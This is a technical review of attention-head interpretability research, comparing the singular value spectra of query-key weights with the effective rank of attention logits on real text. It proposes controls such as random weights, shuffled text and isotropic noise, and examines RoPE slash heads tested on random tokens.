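The unevenness is easiest to see in LLaMA-3.2-1B. Its top component holds 6% of the sum of squared singular values, compared with 1.6% in a flat spectrum. The weakest ten components together hold about 1%, compared with 16% in a flat spectrum. The largest singular value is therefore more than seven times a typical one among the last ten. These figures are medians over heads, so they need not describe any particular head. Some of the unevenness would exist without training, because the product of two random matrices also has unequal singular values.

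Lee's argument that discarding any set of directions loses a proportional part of a head's capacity is contradicted by the paper's own figures. Dropping the weakest 24 of LLaMA-3.2-1B's 64 directions, more than a third, loses 8% of the sum of squares. In Mistral-7B, the top 40 of 128 directions hold 72% of it. The learned matrices are somewhat compressible, though much less so than the logits.

The spectrum gives researchers who interpret heads from their weights some reason to start with the top singular directions. But in the models with 128-dimensional heads, the top ten directions account for only 25% to 29% of the sum of squared singular values, so examining only those would leave out most of $M$.

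The separate query and key weights can have flatter spectra than $M$. For GPT-2 small, *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that every head's query and key matrices have rank 64. Their effective rank, which would be 64 if all 64 singular values were equal, is fairly close to that on average, though some heads fall noticeably below. Multiplying the two matrices can make the spectrum steeper or flatter. Suppose $W_Q$ and $W_K$ each stretch one of the head's 64 dimensions 3 times as much as the rest. If they stretch the same dimension, $M$ has one singular value 9 times the others. If they stretch different dimensions, $M$ has two singular values 3 times the others. In a head with only two dimensions, this second case would make $M$'s spectrum perfectly flat, although neither factor's spectrum was.

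### What the gap can establish

If inputs were equally large in every direction, the logits would inherit the weight spectrum, and the median head of Mistral-7B would need about 66 components to reach 90%, instead of the 10 it needs on real text. The figure of 66 is approximate because it ignores the position rotation and because a sample of 256 tokens would never be perfectly even. Even so, the difference is large enough to conclude that the weights alone are not enough to produce logits of such low rank.

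This amounts to keeping $M$ and changing the inputs, which is one of the two replacements that would separate the possible causes. Lee did not make the other, which keeps the text's inputs and replaces $M$ with a flat matrix. The study also does not report a spectrum for the inputs, although their low dimension is the conjectured cause.

The same gap could arise from inputs that are not low-dimensional but overlap with the weights in only a few directions. Suppose a head's $M$ has 64 equal singular values and pairs each of its directions with itself. Suppose also that the inputs are equally large along 1,000 directions, only ten of which are among the head's 64. The weights then need 58 components to reach 90% and the logits need 9, a gap much like the ones in the table. The inputs need 900, but someone who saw only the weight and logit spectra could not tell.

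Measurements of the queries and keys narrow this down only slightly. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) reports that queries and keys have a low stable rank in every layer of a 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model, usually a little lower than that of the values. This extends the pattern to a model ten times the size of Lee's largest. But the head's weights have already transformed the inputs into queries and keys, so these would also look low-dimensional in the example with 1,000 directions. A large average key also lowers the stable rank, although it doesn't affect attention. In the companion paper, Lee notes that keys use all of a head's dimensions, but very unequally. On 256-token texts in GPT-2, the largest singular value of a head's table of keys is typically 49 times the smallest.

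Pooled medians also hide how much heads differ. Li and Yao found that in a typical GPT-2 layer, the highest stable rank among the heads was about four times the lowest. They measured stable rank after the softmax, so the spread in the logits could be larger or smaller. A model-wide median of 10 could combine heads whose low rank comes from their weights with heads whose low rank comes from their inputs.

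### Splitting scores into mutual and directional parts

Jamil and Kapadia (2026), in *The Routing and Filtering Structure of Attention*, compared text and weights layer by layer. They studied 1,776 heads in three sizes of GPT-2, in BERT-base and in Pythia-410M. Before measuring any ranks, they split each table of logits into two parts. With two tokens, the split might look like this:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2 & 5\\ 1 & 3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 3\\ 3 & 3\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0 & 2\\ -2 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

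The first token gives the second a score of 5, and the second gives the first a score of 1. Their average, 3, appears twice in the first matrix on the right, which is symmetric: it stays the same when rows and columns swap places. The second matrix records how far each score lies from that average, +2 in one direction and −2 in the other. It is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping rows and columns reverses every sign. For a table of any size, the two parts are

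$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}(Z + Z^T), \qquad R = \tfrac{1}{2}(Z - Z^T).$$

Jamil and Kapadia call the symmetric part of the logits filtering, because it measures how relevant two tokens are to each other. They call the skew-symmetric part routing, because it measures which of the two tokens attends more to the other. $M$ splits in the same way. In a model without RoPE, the skew-symmetric part of the logits comes only from the skew-symmetric part of $M$, so it makes sense to compare the ranks of these two parts. Saponati and colleagues had earlier split $M$ this way to score how symmetric a model's weights are, but they did not measure how many components each part uses on text.

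Effective rank here is the sum of the singular values divided by the largest. The singular values of a skew-symmetric matrix come in equal pairs, so any nonzero skew-symmetric matrix has an effective rank of at least 2. On text, Jamil and Kapadia found an effective rank of 2.0 to 5.2 for the skew-symmetric part in GPT-2 and Pythia, and 3.8 to 6.2 in BERT. At the minimum of 2.0, one pair of patterns accounts for practically all of the skew-symmetric part. In the weights, the effective rank was 2 to 7 times as large.

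Both studies include the smallest GPT-2. Lee finds that its weights need 49 components, while Jamil and Kapadia report no more than about 23 for the skew-symmetric part of the weights in any of their models. These results are not directly comparable and do not conflict, because they concern different matrices and use different measures.

The skew-symmetric part is also the smaller one in most heads. The squared entries of the two parts add up to the same total as those of the full table, so the ratio of the parts' sizes determines each part's share of that total. In the median Pythia head, the skew-symmetric part is 0.39 times the size of the symmetric part, so it holds about 13% of the total. In GPT-2 and BERT, the ratio is about 0.7 or lower, which puts the share at about a third or less. The gap that Jamil and Kapadia measured therefore applies to a minority of what a head computes, and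 the gap for the rest could be larger or smaller.

The measurements used six passages of 10 to 49 tokens, and such short texts probably inflate the gap. The table for a 10-token sentence has at most 10 nonzero singular values, while the skew-symmetric part of $M$ can have up to $2d_h$, which is 128 in these models.

### Changes from layer to layer

In Pythia, the effective rank on text falls from 3.92 in the first layer to 2.00 in the last, and the rank of the weights also falls, from 10–13 in the first eighteen layers to 5–8 in the final ones. BERT has higher ranks than the other models, both on text and in its weights. The two ranks match less closely in GPT-2, where the rank on text dips in the early-middle layers and then rises to a plateau, while the rank of the weights rises towards the middle of the network and then levels off. Jamil and Kapadia write in their introduction that heads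 do not make use of the weights' depth profile, but in their results they call the two profiles consistent. These descriptions are incompatible, and the Pythia figures support the second.

The rank of the weights and the rank of the logits fall together, which suggests that they are related. But the weights may not be what lowers the rank on text, because later layers may receive less varied inputs and training may fit the weights to them. Yu and colleagues observed a related pattern in the forecasting model Chronos, where the inputs use more directions in later layers and the query weights have a higher rank there. This trend is the opposite of Pythia's, but the weights and the vectors they process again change together. In the language model T5, Yu and colleagues found that the rank of the weights rose only when they counted just the larger singular values, since counts that included small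 ones were already close to the maximum in every layer.

Jamil and Kapadia also trained models with about 125 million parameters. In the standard design, the effective rank of the skew-symmetric part on text is 2.74 in the first of twelve layers, peaks at 5.04 in the eighth and falls to 4.31 in the last. The effective rank in the weights peaks at about 18 in the tenth layer and falls to 12 in the last. In a second design, they removed layer normalisation, replaced the logits with a skew-symmetric table and subtracted a positive number from each token's diagonal entry. In the last layer of this model, the effective rank is much lower on text (4.05) than in the weights (19.45).

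In the first layer of the model with skew-symmetric scores, the effective rank is almost the same on text (2.00) as in the weights (2.05). The learned matrix consists almost entirely of one pair of singular directions, so its scores will have an effective rank close to 2 on nearly any text that uses those directions. The layer's low rank is therefore already present in the weights. This model predicts text worse than the standard one, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 37.4 against 27.9, and no widely used language model has this design. But both models learned from the same text, and the standard model's weights show no such collapse, so language data alone do not determine how evenly the singular values of a head's weights are distributed.

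## Controls needed for a fair comparison

The apparent gap between the weight spectrum and the logit spectrum depends partly on how it is measured. A short text lowers the effective rank of the logits regardless of its content, and a single token with a high logit for every query can add a component that outweighs the rest. It is also hard to judge how flat a trained head's weight spectrum is without comparing it with an untrained head's.

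### What untrained weights give

Since even random weights give $M$ somewhat unequal singular values, an untrained head is a better reference than a perfectly flat spectrum. Suppose the entries of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The nonzero squared singular values of $M$ are the eigenvalues of $AB$, where $A = W_Q W_Q^T$ and $B = W_K W_K^T$ are both $d_h \times d_h$. Each diagonal entry of $A$ is the squared length of a row of $W_Q$, which is about $d_{model}$. Each off-diagonal entry is the dot product of two unrelated rows, which has mean 0 and variance $d_{model}$. The squared eigenvalues of $A$ therefore add up to about

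$$d_h d_{model}^2 + d_h^2 d_{model} = d_h d_{model}^2\left(1 + \frac{d_h}{d_{model}}\right).$$

Equal eigenvalues would give the same expression without the bracket, so randomness adds an excess of $d_h/d_{model}$. $B$ has the same excess, and in large matrices the two excesses add up in the product. This gives a participation ratio of

$$\text{PR}(M) \approx \frac{d_h}{1 + 2d_h/d_{model}}.$$

For GPT-2, with $d_h = 64$ and $d_{model} = 768$, the result is 55 out of 64, so an untrained head of this shape has a nearly flat singular value spectrum.

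For untrained weights in the same large-matrix limit, the effective rank at 90% is about 52 with GPT-2's dimensions and about 109 with Mistral-7B's. Lee's medians for the trained models are 49 and 66. So GPT-2's weight spectrum is close to an untrained one, while Mistral's is much steeper.

*Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, an unfinished blog post, reports a similar pattern. It compares each head's query-key matrix with simulated random matrices. Most GPT-2 heads have a participation ratio near the random value, although a few in the earliest layers have one or two dominant singular values. Larger models, including the larger Pythia models, have systematically lower ratios. Rotating all the singular directions of $M$ leaves its singular values unchanged, so training could align a head's directions with its inputs without changing the spectrum. The post's conclusion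 that training has not singled out any direction therefore doesn't follow from a random-looking spectrum.

The random reference must also match the type of matrix being tested. Analysts often use the Marchenko–Pastur law, which gives the range of squared singular values for a single large random matrix. For GPT-2's dimensions, the top of that range is 1.66 times the average squared singular value. For the product $W_Q^T W_K$, it is about 2.04 times the average, so using the single-matrix law would lead analysts to mistake some singular values of a random product for learned structure. Hayase, Collins and Karakida (2025) prove in *Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention* that the spectrum of attention weights after the softmax also departs from the Marchenko–Pastur law, so those weights need their own reference.

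*Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) applies the Marchenko–Pastur law to whole query and key matrices, with all the heads of a layer stacked together, and treats singular values above the random range as learned structure. In LLaMA-2-7B's query weights, these make up 37% of the singular values and account for 88% of the sum of squares. But the paper's noise estimate places the median squared singular value in the middle of the random range. In a random square matrix, the squared singular values range from 0 to 4 times their average, and their median is only 0.65 times the average. With the usual formula for the top of the range, the paper's cutoff would therefore be about 1.3 times the average instead of 4. About 31% of the singular values of a purely random matrix would then count as learned, and they would account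 for 72% of the sum of squares, so most of the reported structure would appear in random weights too.

### Centring and attention sinks

Row-centring removes the average key from the logits but not the average query. This leaves the rank-one term $\mathbf{1}\,(\tilde{X} M^T \mu)^T$, where $\mu$ is again the mean input and $\tilde{X}$ the deviations from it. The term adds an amount to each key's logit that is the same for every query. An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a lot of attention from nearly every query regardless of the text. Its effect on the logits is mostly in this term.

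A sink's share of the spectrum depends on how much the other scores vary. In the LLaMA-3.2-1B head that Lee plotted, the first token scores about 6.1 above the row mean. In a 256-token table, its column would hold about 13% of the sum of squares if the other scores in a row had a standard deviation of 1, and about 62% if it were 0.3. Other keys can also have bonuses shared across queries, which appear as fainter vertical stripes in Lee's plot. All of these bonuses fall into the same rank-one term.

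Double centring subtracts each column's mean as well as each row's, which leaves only $\tilde{X} M \tilde{X}^T$, the part that describes how different queries prefer different keys. It shouldn't replace row-centring, because the shared bonus it removes does affect attention. The two results are most useful together. If a head needs 2 components after row-centring and 30 after double centring, it has one strong shared preference on top of varied matching between tokens. If it needs 2 and then 3, the matching between tokens is simple too. Lee reports only row-centred logits, so GPT-2's median of 2 is consistent with either case.

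The shared part is probably large. *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (2026) gives each head a learned bonus that depends only on the key token. Although the bonus isn't constrained to match any statistic of the scores, it comes to approximate the column mean of the logits, more closely in deeper layers. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes sinks as a nearly fixed bias that contributes about equally across queries and inputs. When researchers gave models a learnable key bias, the sink moved from the token to the bias. Because a learned parameter can take over this component, the component is weak evidence that the text causes the low rank.

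In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, Kim, Shin and Park (2026) compared attention outputs just before and just after a learned gate that scales each head's output. They used a Qwen model with about a billion parameters and 16 samples of 512 tokens. Earlier work had found that such gates cut the share of attention going to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. The strongest pattern across tokens was often closely aligned with attention to the sinks before the gate, but that alignment fell sharply after it, and the effective rank rose. Because outputs also depend on the values, the experiment doesn't show how far sinks lower the effective rank of the logits.

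### Scores the model never uses

In a full table of logits for 256 tokens, 32,640 of the 65,536 entries are scores for later tokens. The causal mask discards these scores, so training never adjusts them directly.

Lee's companion paper compares the full table with its causal part, averaging over three models. Five components capture 0.89 of the sum of squares in the full table and 0.76 in the causal part, while ten capture 0.94 and 0.85. Measuring the full table therefore makes the scores the model uses look more compressible than they are.

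Some of this difference may be an artefact of how the causal table was filled in. SVD needs a complete table, and the paper doesn't specify which values fill the future positions. If they are zeros, the triangular edge they create adds components. For example, a table of ones has rank one, but if every entry above the diagonal is changed to zero, the first component accounts for only 81% of the sum of its squared entries. Lee attributes the difference to the row means, which cover all tokens in one version and only the visible tokens in the other.

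A rectangular block avoids the problem. In a 256-token text, the last 128 tokens can attend to all of the first 128, so the scores between them form a complete 128 by 128 table that needs no filling. However, the block leaves out most pairs of nearby tokens. A fit that minimises the error on the unmasked entries alone would include them, but it takes more computation than SVD. For double centring, fitting the row and column effects together on the unmasked entries is safer than subtracting simple averages, because each column of the causal table has a different set of queries.

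### Position

A head with RoPE has a separate query-key matrix $M_D = W_Q^T R_D W_K$ for each distance $D$, where $R_D$ is the rotation for that distance. The weight spectrum is usually computed only from $M_0$, which applies when a token attends to itself. Lee compared the spectrum of $M_0$ with logits from rotated queries and keys, so in four of the five models the logits reflect the distance between tokens but the spectrum does not.

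Rotation can greatly change the singular values of $M$. Take a head with two dimensions whose $W_Q$ and $W_K$ both stretch the first dimension threefold and leave the second unchanged. At distance zero, the singular values are 9 and 1. After a quarter turn, the stretched dimension of the queries lines up with the unstretched dimension of the keys, and both singular values are 3. In a standard RoPE head, the fastest-rotating pair of dimensions makes a quarter turn in less than two tokens, while the slowest takes more than ten thousand.

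Sanyal and colleagues note that rotation acts after the weights have projected the inputs, so a head reads the same input directions at every distance. Emadi (2026), in *Rank-Aware Spectral Bounds on Attention Logits for Stable Low-Precision Training*, checked every layer of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B and found that no rotation raised the largest singular value above its unrotated level. This does not show how rotation affects the other singular values, so an analyst still needs the spectrum of $M_D$ at several distances. Computing it takes little computation because the QR shortcut that Lee used for $M$ also works for $M_D$.

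Rotation also adds components to the logits that don't depend on the text's content. If every token had the same query and the same key before rotation, the scores would still vary with distance. Each rotating pair of dimensions would add a wave across the table, and each wave takes two components to represent. Row-centring doesn't remove these waves.

*KV-COBRA* (Ha, Lee and Jeon, 2026), which presents a method for compressing stored keys, reports a related effect in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Every compression method tested worked better on pre-RoPE keys. RoPE rotates the key distribution differently at each position, so the average over positions is closer to isotropic (equally large in all directions). The pairs of dimensions that rotate fastest become isotropic first. The effective rank of rotated logits may therefore overstate how many directions the content uses,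 which would make the gap look smaller than it is. Computing the logits a second time without rotation gives a table that matches $M_0$.

GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token vectors at the start, so it doesn't have this problem. But position is then part of $X$, and comparing the two spectra means counting it as data even though the position vectors are parameters.

### Biases, gains and shared keys

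Some models, including GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5, add constant vectors $b_Q$ and $b_K$ to their queries and keys. The unscaled score becomes

$$x_i^T M x_j + x_i^T W_Q^T b_K + b_Q^T W_K x_j + b_Q^T b_K.$$

Row-centring removes the second and fourth terms because they are the same for every key. The third, $b_Q^T W_K x_j$, remains and raises the logits of certain keys for every query, just as an average query would. If an analyst computes the weight spectrum from $W_Q$ and $W_K$ alone, as Lee did, this term appears only in the logits and looks like an effect of the text. Appending a 1 to every input and the biases to the weights includes the term in the weight spectrum. That spectrum depends on the size of the added coordinate, so it is clearer to report it both with and without the biases.

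The learned gains of layer normalisation raise a similar problem, since they can count as part of $X$ or of $M$. They are parameters, so a test of whether the weights cause the low rank should include them in $M$. With some versions and settings, the interpretability library TransformerLens multiplies the gains into the weights when it loads a model, which the analyst may not notice. The gains can matter a lot, because uneven gains would change the effective rank. Mistral's weights also have a very different scale from LLaMA's, and the post on singular value structure attributes this to how the models handle normalisation, but a uniform difference in scale wouldn't affect the effective rank.

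When several query heads share a key head, the effective rank of each query head can understate how many directions the shared keys need. Mistral-7B has four query heads for each key head. If each query head uses 10 key-side directions, the group could use anywhere from 10 to 40, depending on how much those directions overlap. For key compression, the useful measurement is the effective rank of the whole group's queries combined in one matrix.

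### Text length and threshold

Even without any structure in the inputs or the weights, a short text produces an uneven logit spectrum. Suppose a head has equal singular values and its inputs are random vectors with no preferred direction. Its queries and keys over $L$ tokens are then two random matrices, and the earlier calculation applies with $L$ in place of $d_{model}$:

$$\text{PR}(Z) \approx \frac{d_h}{1 + 2d_h/L}.$$

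With 256 tokens, as in Lee's study, a 128-dimensional head has a participation ratio of 64. Its effective rank at 90% is about 70, compared with 116 for a flat spectrum. Mistral-7B's uneven weights would lower this further, perhaps into the forties. Lee measured 10 on real text, so short texts explain part of the gap but far from all of it. With 2,560 tokens, sampling would lower the participation ratio by less than 10%.

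Longer texts also bring in more varied content. In Lee's companion paper, twenty components account for 98% of the sum of squares at 256 tokens and 96% at 512 to 1,024. A study should therefore repeat its measurement at several text lengths until the result stops changing. Plotting the cumulative share for every number of components avoids choosing a threshold, and that choice changed the size of Lee's gap severalfold.

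### A crossed test

These controls fit into a single experiment that varies the weights and the inputs separately. For each head, the analyst measures the logit spectrum in eight conditions:

| Weights | Real text | Shuffled text | Covariance-matched noise | Isotropic noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | The usual measurement | Effect of word order | Effect of position and the causal mask | What the weights produce alone |
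| Random | What the inputs produce alone | The same, without word order | Check on the inputs' second moments | What chance produces |

The shuffled-text control must shuffle the tokens before they enter the model. Without RoPE or a mask, shuffling the recorded input vectors instead would only reorder the table's rows and columns, which leaves its singular values unchanged.

Covariance-matched noise consists of random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real inputs, and therefore the same $C$. In a model without RoPE, the full-table spectrum depends on the inputs only through $C^{1/2} M C^{1/2}$, so this noise must give nearly the same spectrum as the real text. If it doesn't, either the sample is too small or the code has a bug. With RoPE or a causal mask, the spectra can differ, and a difference would show that the order of the vectors matters.

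Isotropic noise is useful as a control because it has none of the structure that a head's inputs normally have. *How Does Attention Help?* (2026) shows that even GPT-2's token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, have about 10 to 30 directions that stand out from the rest.

Testing random weights on real text and trained weights on isotropic noise shows whether low effective rank comes from the inputs, the weights or the match between them. If the effective rank stays low in both tests, the inputs and the weights are each enough to produce it. If shuffled text gives the same effective rank as real text, the low rank doesn't depend on grammar or sentence meaning, though it could still depend on which words the text contains.

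Gaussian weights replace both the singular values and the singular directions of $M$. A more precise control keeps the trained singular values but randomizes the directions, so any rise in effective rank comes from the lost alignment with the inputs. Another control tests whether the unequal singular values matter by setting them all equal and keeping the trained directions.

The whole experiment should also be run on an untrained model to check which results depend on training. In all 16 trained models in Lee's companion paper, the largest squared key length in a text is about 1.5 times the average. The companion paper reports about the same ratio in randomly initialised models, so the ratio can't be evidence for anything that training or language adds. The main paper nevertheless presents it as a reflection of the low-dimensional geometry that language gives to a model's vectors.

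Using an untrained model can reverse a result. *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026) compressed the attention weights of GPT-2 to an eighth of their rank. This raised the effective rank of the token vectors in every layer when the weights were random, but lowered it when they were trained, from 4.21 to 3.55 in layer 8. An untrained model can't replace the random-weights row in the table, however, because its embeddings and earlier layers are also random, which changes the inputs to attention. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), the outputs of first-layer heads in Pythia models have an effective rank of about 60 at the start of training and 2 to 30 at the end. The weights and embeddings both change during training, so either could have caused the drop.

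Intermediate checkpoints are also useful, because a short training run could suggest a pattern that a fully trained model no longer has. *Query Expansion and Key Specialization in Transformer Attention Geometry* (2026) tracked six series of models through training. In GPT-2 small, the queries spread over more directions than the keys early on, but the difference later shrank. The effective rank of the weights, tracked separately, did not account for this trend.

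Published work covers the conditions in the table unevenly. Lee, Jamil and Kapadia, and others have measured trained weights on real text, and an experiment with random tokens comes close to the shuffled condition. The formulas above give the result for random weights on isotropic noise without an experiment.

Emadi provides part of the comparison between real and isotropic inputs. Using 718 tokens of ordinary text, Emadi measured how much of the inputs' squared length in Mistral-7B lies in the directions that a layer's key weights act on. These are 1,024 of 4,096 directions, so isotropic inputs would have a quarter of their squared length there. Real inputs had about 94% there in the first layer (3.74 times as much) and 35% in the last (1.40 times). A random set of 1,024 directions would also contain a quarter on average, however concentrated the inputs were. The excess must so come from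 a match between the weights and the inputs, although the inputs' shared mean may account for much of it. Emadi pooled the key heads of each layer and did not measure the effective rank of the logits.

No one seems to have tested random weights on inputs recorded from a trained model yet, though this would test Lee's explanation most directly. It would also be among the easiest conditions to run, because it needs no training and only one pass of the model over each text.

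## Experiments that change the input data

If the structure of language makes attention scores low-rank, giving a trained model text without that structure should change how its heads behave. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, ran such a test on slash heads, which attend mostly to tokens at one fixed distance back, whatever those tokens are. In a plot of the attention weights, a slash head produces a bright line parallel to the diagonal. The best-known slash heads attend to the previous token, which helps a model continue a repeated sequence because a later head can use their output to find earlier occurrences of the current token and attend to what followed.

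### The random-token test

Cheng and colleagues searched for slash heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B. They ran each model on 500 prompts from LongBench v2, a benchmark of questions about long documents, and cut every prompt to 6,000 tokens. For each head and distance, they computed a slash score, the average attention weight that tokens give to the token that many positions earlier. They left out the first four positions because attention sinks would distort the average. A head counted as a slash head if it scored at least 0.1 at some distance from 0 to 4, where 0 means that a token attends to itself. Uniform attention would give a score of about 0.0012.

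They then replaced the documents with 500 prompts of 6,000 random tokens, with every token in the vocabulary equally likely at each position. These prompts lack grammar, meaning and normal word frequencies.

Most slash heads kept more than half of their score. The paper gives separate figures for 38 combinations of head and distance. The score rose in 19 of them, fell in 14 and stayed the same to three decimals in 5. It fell below half of its original value in only one, the last row here:

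| Model | Head | Distance | Score on documents | Score on random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | layer 13, head 3 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.752 |
| Llama3-8B | layer 1, head 20 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.749 |
| Llama3-8B | layer 12, head 12 | 0 | 0.698 | 0.667 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | layer 21, head 15 | 1 | 0.699 | 0.840 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | layer 6, head 15 | 4 | 0.114 | 0.049 |

The increases may occur because random text contains few related tokens, so less attention goes to tokens that match in meaning. Cheng and colleagues did not test this.

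They also found much weaker slash patterns at distances of 500 to 5,000 tokens in Llama3 and Qwen2.5, using a threshold of 0.001. Regularities in the documents, such as a repeated page layout, could push a head over such a low threshold. But 21 of the 24 heads listed kept more than half their score on random tokens, which have no such regularities. In one Qwen head, the token 2,294 places back received 0.7% of the attention in documents and 2.3% in random text.

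The test shows that the slash pattern comes from what particular heads have learned and does not need meaningful text. Cheng and colleagues go too far in concluding that the pattern is "intrinsic to the model architecture", because most heads in these models have the same architecture but no slash pattern.

### Queries and keys that barely vary

The slash score measures attention weights and says nothing about rank. To find out how the pattern arises, Cheng and colleagues computed the singular values of each slash head's queries and keys before the position rotation. They did the same for the head's inputs and for its query and key weights. For five of the heads, the number of components needed to reach 95% of the summed squares is:

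| Model | Head | Queries | Keys | Inputs | $W_Q$ | $W_K$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | layer 0, head 1 | 3 | 1 | 180 | 210 | 194 |
| Llama3-8B | layer 14, head 26 | 1 | 23 | 400 | 80 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | layer 21, head 15 | 1 | 33 | 360 | 109 | 105 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | layer 1, head 3 | 3 | 1 | 155 | 82 | 82 |
| Gemma-7B | layer 0, head 4 | 2 | 2 | 180 | 10 | 10 |

Queries, keys and weights have at most 256 components in Gemma and 128 in the other two models. In the first four heads, the queries or the keys are almost rank-one, although both the inputs and the weights are spread over many directions. The fifth head is an exception because its weights are concentrated in about ten directions.

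In each model's slash heads, a single component holds on average more than 90% of the summed squares of either the queries or the keys. But in 8 of the 29 slash heads with separate figures, no component holds more than 90% of either, including a Gemma head in which every token attends almost entirely to itself.

In many of these heads, only the queries or only the keys are nearly constant, but that can be enough to keep the scores from varying much. In the Llama3 head in the table, the queries are almost the same for every token, while 21% of the keys' summed squares lie outside their main direction. If those deviations pointed in random directions in the head's 128-dimensional space, the component of each one along a fixed query would be only about $1/\sqrt{128}$, or 9%, of its length, so the variation in the keys would barely affect the scores.

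### The cone explanation

Cheng and colleagues looked for the source of the near-constant queries and keys in the first layer, where a head's inputs are the token embeddings. They propose that the embeddings lie approximately on a cone, all at about the same angle to one axis. Once normalisation has given them equal lengths, they have about the same component along that axis, however much they differ in other directions.

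A head's weights then select the axis. For each first-layer slash head in Gemma and Llama3, Cheng and colleagues found the singular direction of the query weights through which the whole vocabulary has the largest total effect, and did the same for the key weights. The standard deviation of the tokens' components along those directions was 4% to 8% of the mean in Gemma and 8% to 34% in Llama3. Along a random direction, it was about ten times the mean or more.

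A rough calculation shows that a head can have almost rank-one queries even when its weight spectrum is flat and its inputs are only moderately concentrated along one direction. In Llama3's first layer, one direction holds 31% of the summed squares of the inputs. The inputs have 4,096 dimensions, and a head's queries depend on only 128 of them. Suppose these 128 include the strong direction and the other 69% is spread evenly over the remaining dimensions. The head then receives the whole 31%, but only 127/4,095 of the 69%, or about 2% of the total. If all singular values of $W_Q$ were equal, about 94% of the queries' summed squares would lie along one direction. Cheng and colleagues measured 96% for the queries of two slash heads in this layer and 86% for the keys they share.

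If the head's 128 directions were random, they would capture the same small fraction of the strong direction as of every other direction, so the strong direction's share would stay near 31%. The near-constant queries therefore depend on how the weights align with the inputs, as in the alignment formula.

Cheng and colleagues tested the cone only in the first layer. In later layers, they found the same contrast between varied inputs and nearly constant queries or keys, but they did not identify a shared axis. Earlier layers could produce such an axis, since hidden states often have a large mean, but this is a guess for these heads.

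### Large biases in Qwen

Qwen2.5's token vectors do not line up with the weights as Gemma's do. In two of Qwen2.5's first-layer slash heads, the strongest singular direction accounts for 17% to 28% of what the weights extract from a typical token, compared with about 90% or more in Gemma. Cheng and colleagues attribute the near-constant vectors to the constant biases that Qwen2.5 adds to its queries and keys.

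Their figures support this. One sentence in the paper states the opposite, that the hidden states are much larger than the biases, but it is almost certainly a slip, because the biases are longer than the average projected token vector in all seven first-layer heads in their table. For keys, the biases have lengths of 109 to 467, and the projected tokens 7 to 10. In the most extreme case, the bias supplies more than 99.9% of a key's squared length.

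For queries, the difference is often much smaller. In the head whose key bias has a length of 467, the query bias has a length of 8.5 and the projected tokens have an average length of 6.3. This fits the measured ranks, since that head's queries need 23 components to reach 95% of their summed squares and its keys need one.

A bias is a parameter that stays the same for every input, so no text could make these first-layer keys vary much. The parameters alone are enough to make the keys low-rank. $W_K$ has a fairly flat spectrum in these heads, so the low rank appears in the spectrum of $M$ only if $M$ includes the biases.

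### How RoPE produces the slash

Without position information, a head with the same key for every token could only give uniform attention. With RoPE, each rotating pair of dimensions adds a wave to the scores, even if every token has the same query $q$ and the same key $k$ before the rotation. For pair $\ell$, let $a_\ell$ be the length of the query's part times the length of the key's part, and let $\varphi_\ell$ be the angle between them. If pair $\ell$ turns by $\theta_\ell$ per token, the unscaled score is

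$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_{\ell=1}^{d_h/2} a_\ell \cos\big(\theta_\ell (i-j) + \varphi_\ell\big).$$

Each term is one of these waves, and at most distances the waves partly cancel. The score peaks at a distance $\Delta$ where their crests line up, meaning that $\varphi_\ell$ is close to $-\theta_\ell\Delta$ (modulo $2\pi$) for the pairs with large $a_\ell$.

All heads in a model use the same RoPE frequencies $\theta_\ell$, but their slashes lie at different distances. The difference must come from $a_\ell$ and $\varphi_\ell$, which set how the RoPE waves add up. These depend on the head's learned weights and biases and on the direction that its inputs share. The frequencies therefore don't entirely determine the slash pattern, although Cheng and colleagues write that they do.

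To test which frequencies matter, Cheng and colleagues left a few pairs unrotated and recomputed the slash scores. Leaving some of the fastest-rotating pairs unrotated lowered the score of the Llama3 head in layer 14 from 0.516 to 0.077. The score was still 0.509 when they did this to medium-frequency pairs and 0.515 for low-frequency pairs. This makes sense for short distances, because only fast pairs rotate noticeably between one token and the next. The Gemma results are less clear, because two heads have the same score to three decimals whichever group of pairs is left unrotated, which suggests a measurement error.

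Slash heads need not have low-rank logits, because each wave adds two components to the logit table. If the 20 fastest pairs contributed equally on a long text, the logits would have about 40 components of similar size, and it would take 36 of them to reach 90% of the summed squares. A slash head can therefore have almost rank-one keys but high-rank logits. Cheng and colleagues use "low rank" to describe something other than the logit spectra that Lee measured, and slash heads are unlikely to explain why Lee's medians are so low.

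### What random tokens leave in place

The random-token test counts against the view that language in the input text causes the behaviour of these heads. The slashes remained even though grammar, meaning, word order and word frequency were all missing. The near-constant queries and keys give a reason for this, since a head that receives almost the same vectors from any token is little affected by which tokens the text contains.

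Random tokens still pass through the trained embedding table and the earlier layers, so the inputs keep any direction that all token vectors share. Random-token input is therefore roughly equivalent to the shuffled-text condition in the crossed test, not to isotropic noise. Feeding isotropic vectors directly into the heads would test the cone explanation. If that explanation is right, first-layer slashes in Gemma and Llama3 should disappear, because the vectors would have no common direction, while those in Qwen should survive best in heads where large biases dominate both queries and keys. Cheng and colleagues did not run this experiment.

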